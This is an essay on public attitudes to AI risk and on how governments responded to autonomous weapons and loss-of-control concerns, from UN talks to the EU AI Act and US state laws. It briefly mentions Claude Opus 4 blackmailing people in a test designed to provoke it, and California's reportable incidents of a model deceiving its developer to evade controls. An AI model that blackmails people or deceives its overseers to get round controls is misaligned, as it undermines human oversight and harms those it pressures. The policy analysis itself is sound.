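### What people picture when they think of AI

Questioning the same people twice is a better way to study news. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They first surveyed a national sample in March 2020, in the Skynet and Ultron experiment, and reached 1,205 of the same people again that autumn.

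A March survey asked what first came to mind about AI. Thirteen percent of respondents gave an answer that fitted the Pandora's box frame, and 9 percent gave one that fitted the social progress frame. In 114 news stories from the same period, social progress appeared in 55 percent and Pandora's box in 33 percent, so people had evidently got some of their pessimism elsewhere. Respondents who followed technology news more often were more likely to give either kind of answer and less likely to name a film.

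Only 56 people mentioned the end of the world or an AI takeover, and 35 named the Terminator or Skynet, together less than 5 percent of the sample. But 554 people mentioned robots, and nobody recorded whether they meant helpful or hostile ones. After Brewer and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and education, people who named a film were no less favorable to AI than others.

Between the two interviews, people who followed technology news nearly every day became more favorable to AI than people who seldom did, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Mostly hopeful coverage would be expected to shift opinion this way, but the difference is modest, and Brewer and colleagues asked about technology news in general. People who enjoy gadgets may both follow such news and warm to AI, and statistical controls may not remove that influence.

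Watching science fiction did not by itself predict any change. But among frequent viewers, those who often talked about technology ended up at 1.77 on the scale, compared with 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing films give people more to talk about than friendly ones. They also warn against reading too much into this result, because all such combinations together explained less than an additional one percent of the variation in attitudes.

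For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected about 12,000 answers between May 2023, the month of the extinction statement, and August 2024. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 categories. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10 percent each, followed by a search engine at 9 percent and an assistant at 8 percent. Another 8 percent described a robot, including one compared to the Terminator and one that "tries to think" but has no feelings. Half a percent described a thief, the only category whose average warmth score was cold.

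Fewer than one person in ten mentioned a robot of any kind, and plainly not all of them meant a killer robot. Over the period, the answers became warmer and more human-like, with more people mentioning friends and teachers and fewer mentioning computers. People also mentioned robots more often, but usually not as enemies.

The study has two weaknesses as a measure of fear. First, asking how AI works invites people to describe a mechanism, and someone who expects AI to kill everybody might still compare it to a calculator. Second, the warmth score comes from software that compares words. The software gave a warm rating to an answer that likened AI to a gentle dog that might suddenly bite, which is close to Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub.

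### How high AI ranks

Far more people say AI worries them than put it near the top of a list of threats. In the British survey of 2023, 17 percent chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war and 38 percent for climate change. YouGov asked Americans the same question in August 2025 and got almost the same figures, 16 percent for AI and 55 percent for nuclear war. Even fewer people mention AI unprompted, though the Existential Risk Observatory found that the share rose from 6.9 to 12.3 percent in early 2023.

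AI ranks lower still as a political issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 percent said that AI would probably drive humanity extinct, and 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five percent expected extinction but did not name AI, so only about 2 percent did both. Most of those who named AI therefore did not expect it to cause extinction.

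Jobs are a likelier reason. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities went from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026), a much larger and clearer rise than any in fear of extinction over the same period. British worries are similar. In the 2023 survey, 52 percent said their first thoughts about AI concerned its everyday effects, such as on jobs and society, and 17 percent thought first of an apocalypse.

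### Which remedy people favor

No pollster seems to have asked Americans about AI regulation in the same words before and after the 2023 warnings, but support was already high beforehand. In January 2019 Zhang and Dafoe reported that an overwhelming majority thought AI and robots needed careful management. AI Impacts lists a 2022 survey by the non-profit research organization MITRE and the pollster Harris in which 82 percent said that AI should be regulated.

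Britain has the closest thing to trend data. The share of Britons who wanted their government to draw up plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27 percent in 2016 to 44 percent in early 2022 and 64 percent in mid-2023. Nearly half of that increase came before ChatGPT's release. However, 68 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

Age groups that worry more about AI can be less supportive of regulating it. In Monmouth's 2023 survey, adults under 35 were the least worried about extinction, at 46 percent, but the most in favor of a federal agency for AI like the one that approves medicines, at 76 percent. People over 55 were the most worried, at 61 percent, while just under half of everyone aged 35 or older wanted the agency. Party probably explains some of the difference in support, because 70 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans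 were in favor. Coverage that made older readers more worried would not necessarily have increased support for the agency.

By December 2025 the pattern of support was different. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation increased with age in their seven countries and that left-right ideology made no difference. However, they asked whether AI needs regulation at all, which is easier to agree with than creating a new agency. Support was also stronger among people who saw AI as a high risk, but high risk could mean anything from a lost job to a war.

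People distinguish between uses of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents preferred international to national rules most clearly for warfare, and only slightly for policing and the workplace. Monmouth asked in both its surveys about five uses, including armed drones that decide which buildings to attack. The share calling the drones a bad idea rose from 54 to 63 percent, while opposition to robot nurses, delivery trucks, nuclear plant monitors and mining machines stayed about the same or fell. The campaign against killer robots was active throughout those eight years, but armies were also using drones, so either could have contributed to the rise.

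## What governments did after the coverage

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for almost nine years when a 2023 Monmouth poll found that opposition to armed drones had grown. They took up loss of control of AI much later, yet the European Union has a law that covers it, while there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. Newspapers illustrated both subjects with pictures of the same robots, so the pictures alone cannot explain the difference. Officials' writings and the people they cited give better clues.

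### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which chose its name to attract attention, began in April 2013. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, urged states to declare moratoria on the weapons. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and incendiary bombs, agreed to hold a meeting of experts, which took place in Geneva in May 2014. The subject reached an official agenda seven months after the campaign's launch, which is quick for disarmament. The campaign also had the support of Heyns's report and some experienced disarmament organizations, so its name does not fully explain the speed.

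In December 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, none of them binding. One of these, that states should not anthropomorphize the technology when they make policy on it, is the closest any official text comes to a rule against the killer-robot frame.

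The fourth step has not happened. The CCW parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. At their 2018 annual meeting, they agreed to keep talking the following year, for less time. The Future of Life Institute's *Handful of countries including the US and Russia hamper discussions* (2018) blamed the consensus rule. After eight years of talks, the review conference of December 2021 also ended without binding controls, as Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

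The wording of the experts' task has become firmer since then. The 2023 version told them to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Two months later the CCW parties gave the experts until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument. The parties put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, as Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that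 states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

More states have voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons than have said they are open to a treaty. In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). By the campaign's count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and in September just over 70 were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. The General Assembly's disarmament committee had passed its first resolution on the subject in 2023 with 164 votes, so support there was near its ceiling from the start. The discussions spread from Geneva to New York in 2025 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). No state can veto a General Assembly resolution,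 but the resolutions are not binding.

In 2025 a UN committee passed a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. A resolution on the risks of putting AI into the command systems for nuclear weapons got less support, passing by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This was the UN resolution closest to the plot of *The Terminator*, in which the American military hands its nuclear weapons to Skynet, but nuclear-armed states and their allies had more to lose from it.

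Military interests also explain the deadlock in Geneva better than the campaign's name does. At the November 2026 conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered the weapons, and cited its own working paper, which asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and defense. Neither objection, as Jurist reports them, involved science fiction. In 1995 the parties to the same convention, under the same consensus rule, banned lasers designed to blind people, which the big powers could do without. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as supporters of the 1997 landmine ban did, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban.

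At least one government made a rule without prompting from the campaign. In November 2012, five months before its launch, the Pentagon required that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The order binds only the American military and does not ban anything.

The press still uses the campaign's term, "killer robots". An Associated Press story on the November talks, carried by Arab News, was headlined *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Agence France-Presse called the weapons "killer robots to their critics", which makes clear whose term it is. After 13 years, the campaign has press attention and most of the votes, but no treaty.

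### Loss of control before ChatGPT

In October 2016, the White House considered long-term risks from AI in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council. The report described a scenario in which machines improve themselves beyond human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. It noted that science fiction writers had long explored this scenario and that influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it, so the warnings of 2014 and 2015 had reached White House officials.

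*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that, whether or not the fears were justified, the government should do almost exactly the same things for the time being. It should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on the longer term. This is a reasonable argument, but it holds only while the long-term problem needs no preparation of its own.

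The same report contains the technical argument in a passage on ordinary safety engineering, where officials quoted researchers' example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The robot's goal leaves something out, as the program's did in the water example. The report did not connect the vase to the extinction scenario, so its readers would have seen faulty goals treated as an engineering problem and loss of control as a movie plot. President Obama also treated loss of control lightly, joking in an interview with Wired that month that somebody should stay close to the power cord. Bostrom's and Russell's argument is largely about why unplugging a system might not work.

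In April 2018, Britain's House of Lords committee on AI wrote in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* that media coverage was extensive and important but "occasionally can be sensationalist". The committee thought a non-specialist could be forgiven for picturing AI as a humanoid robot, with or without murderous intentions, and treated this as a problem of public understanding. It asked the government to build public trust and explain the risks, but did not want ministers to interfere with reporting or promote only the good side of AI. It also criticized the government for defining autonomous weapons so demandingly that it was out of step with most other governments.

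Three years later, in the *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, British officials wrote that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", using vocabulary from AI safety research. The statement came 14 months before ChatGPT's release and 18 months before the pause letter, but no institution or rule followed until 2023.

### Downing Street, Strasbourg and Bletchley Park

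Officials began to repeat the warnings in the spring of 2023, though they did not always understand them. On 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read OpenAI's Sam Altman an old statement of his that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

The British government moved faster than any other. On 24 April it announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models, mainly so that Britain could build and adopt the technology safely and compete with other countries. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks. When the extinction statement came out six days later, Sunak responded to the news coverage as well as the signatories, saying that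 people would be worried by the reports and that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. In June he announced a global summit on AI safety and put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce, two months after the Financial Times published Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI". The taskforce turned to safety research and became the AI Safety Institute in November.

No other case links a newspaper article to an institution so closely. The article was a long explanation of the alignment problem by an investor who knew the field. But Sunak already had Matt Clifford as an adviser and the government had already set aside the money, so the coverage probably changed the taskforce's purpose rather than leading to its creation.

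On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament. She called it a warning from hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts, and proposed an international panel on AI modeled on the one for climate change. Sunak quoted the same sentence on 26 October, and added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk. The statement was only 22 words long, which made it easy to quote in both newspapers and speeches. Price wrote with some surprise that the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

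At Camp David, President Biden watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which a conscious AI sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" in it. But the White House had begun negotiating with AI companies before the film opened, and Biden's executive order of 30 October dealt mostly with subjects the film doesn't cover, including fraud, discrimination and privacy.

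The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center, on 1 and 2 November. One of its four discussions of risk had "loss of control" in the title. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase conveys that these problems can arise without malice and that what a system does can differ from what people want. Most front pages that spring had conveyed neither point. A week before the summit, British officials had published a discussion paper that went further, explaining how systems might acquire goals their makers did not intend and how strongly experts disagreed about this.

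More than 100 trade unions, charities and campaigners complained in an open letter that the summit left out the people AI was already affecting. The organizers had said beforehand that other international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Speaking in London on the first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris applied the term "existential" to present harms, asking whether it didn't also describe an old man losing his health care because of a faulty algorithm.

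### Laws and an inquiry, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 another House of Lords committee departed from the mood at Bletchley. In *Large language models and generative AI*, it judged apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence exaggerated. It thought it almost certain that no such risk would materialize within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. It wanted ministers not to let these worries distract them from nearer risks and commercial opportunities. But it also found that nobody had warning signs that would show when AI capabilities were escalating out of control, and it recommended compulsory tests for the riskiest models. The committee based its conclusions on testimony from experts and companies, and worried that large firms might shape the rules to suit themselves.

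The European Union's AI Act came into force that August. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the extinction statement, and most of it concerns present harms such as biased hiring software. The rules on general-purpose models were added later. A company that trains a very capable model, by default one that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The preamble's description of these risks repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control and alignment word for word, attributing it to "international approaches". The preamble creates no duties, but the official code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, includes assessing the risk of loss of control.

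The Future of Life Institute had pressed European lawmakers to include general-purpose systems in these rules well before ChatGPT came out. TIME reported in June 2023, a month after Altman urged Congress to regulate AI, that OpenAI had lobbied for lighter treatment of its own models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on the largest models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups.

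In the United States, loss of control was briefly covered by a binding federal requirement that Congress had not passed. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it listed evading human control through deception among the dangers such models might pose. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

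California made two attempts to regulate the largest AI models. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have made the developers of these models take precautions against mass casualties. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement a little over eight months before the bill was introduced. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress opposed it, including Zoe Lofgren, who complained that it was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, though he said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

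Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law based on their report. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Developers do not have to report deception that happens in a test designed to provoke it. Many headlines about Claude Opus 4's blackmail had not mentioned that it happened in such a test.

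New York followed in December 2025 with a law that gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul cited California's law as the model and the federal government's inaction as a reason.

Federal officials have since used a power they already had, the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection authority over unfair or deceptive practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the commission confirmed in mid-October that it had issued the subpoenas as part of an inquiry that began in the summer. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reports that it later demanded testimony as well. The legal question is how companies treated and informed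 their customers. The inquiry could reveal a good deal about systems that behaved in ways their makers did not intend, but it does not set a rule about loss of control.

### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

Official documents record what officials chose to cite, which may not be what persuaded them. Two political scientists tested persuasion more directly, on American state legislators. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how they worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email about 7,300 legislators' offices. Each office received one of six versions at random. The emails contained a story, expert information with fact sheets, or, for the control group, only background on the think tank. Each version also stressed either economic competition or ethics.

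The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links, registered for a webinar on AI or attended it. The published paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that engagement was 28 percent higher than in the control group among offices that got expert information and 34 percent higher among those that got a story. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so the number of extra offices that engaged depends on how many respond to a plain email. If 10 in 100 did, either kind of email would raise that to about 13 in 100, and the two would differ by about 15 offices out of the roughly 2,400 that received each kind.

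Legislators in both parties engaged equally with arguments about ethics and arguments about economics. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, which were also the best placed to inform themselves, and in states that had not yet passed AI laws.

The experiment is evidence against the belief that only technical arguments can get politicians to pay attention to a technical subject. It does not show that stories about killer robots would have worked, because the stories it tested were about rivalry between the United States and China and about Robert Williams, a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Williams's arrest really happened, to a named person, and legislators could do something about it. None of this is true of a fictional killer robot, and an email about one might have done worse than the control. Clicking is also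 a much smaller commitment than putting an issue on the agenda, and the researchers ran the test a year before ChatGPT, when most legislators had heard little about AI.

### What the killer robots changed

The strongest evidence that robot imagery influenced governments is the campaign against autonomous weapons, which had a catchy name and won an agenda item within seven months. The evidence is much weaker for loss of control. Press coverage in 2015 featured robots, Hawking, Musk and thousands of signatures, but no government founded an institution or passed a rule on the subject in the next seven years. By the autumn of 2023, two governments had announced safety institutes. Since the imagery had been present throughout, something else must have made the difference.

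ChatGPT is the most obvious explanation for these actions. Ministers could use it themselves, companies wanted their approval, and voters were asking about it. It would probably have led to taskforces and summits even if nobody had mentioned extinction, as the original aims of the British taskforce suggest. But it does not explain why officials who could have talked only about jobs, cheating and fake videos put loss of control on the program at Bletchley. Sunak and von der Leyen quoted experts in their speeches and did not mention robots, which suggests that the extinction statement and its signatories influenced that decision.

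Some of those experts had direct access to officials. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met officials in Downing Street before the statement came out. In October 2023 Politico reported that a network funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices. Commercial lobbying also grew. According to the research group OpenSecrets, more than 450 organizations lobbied the US government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. Most of them had business interests. The heaviest documented lobbying on loss of control, in Brussels and Sacramento, opposed binding rules.

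Each official refusal came with an argument that did not depend on the films. The White House thought the right policy was the same whether or not the fears were justified, the Lords thought the danger was distant, and Newsom thought a model's size was a bad measure of risk. The White House report did place the concern beside science fiction, and Obama's joke and the Lords' word "apocalyptic" made a similar association. But British officials wrote about "non-aligned" AI in 2021 without any sign of embarrassment, after seven years of Terminator pictures in the press. Ridicule may well have cost the subject some support in private, where documents cannot show it.

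The charge that concern about extinction displaced present harms is the distraction hypothesis applied to governments, and the surveys could not test it. The Bletchley summit gives the charge some support. Only one of its four risk discussions was about AI's effects on society, and the organizers left the remaining problems to other forums. When ministers renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not work on bias. However, they gave security as the reason, and by then the government no longer favored the word "safety".

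Lawmaking points the other way:

- The same month that Newsom vetoed the catastrophe bill, he announced that he had signed 17 others on AI, many of them on deepfakes and other present harms.
- Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. Trump's order of December 2025, which told federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, singled it out for criticism.
- Congress voted in 2025 to make it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.
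- The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and exempts national defense.

State legislatures show the same pattern. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) sort the AI bills that dominate state agendas into those protecting individuals, those protecting the supply of information and those setting up general oversight. Younger, wealthier and more Democratic states pass the most. *How new issues become polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators and debates over laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine whether an early agreement between the parties on AI is breaking down. If it is, party loyalty could matter more than any framing of the issue.

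Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In August 2023, after coverage of extinction risk had peaked, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public.

Governments might have done even more about bias or jobs if nobody had mentioned extinction. But if the warnings had strongly diverted governments from present harms, we would expect fewer laws on those harms than on extinction, and governments passed more. Laws on present harms also had advantages unrelated to coverage of AI risk. For example, a victim of a deepfake can testify to a committee, and few companies will spend much money defending the person who made it.

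The remaining possibility is that the "killer robots" framing made little difference to governments in either direction. For autonomous weapons, this understates its effect on the early steps but is about right for the last one, where the United States and Russia would have had the same interests whatever the weapons were called. For loss of control, it fits most of the record. The phrase that got furthest, from Bletchley into European law, doesn't mention robots and isn't the kind of language headlines use.
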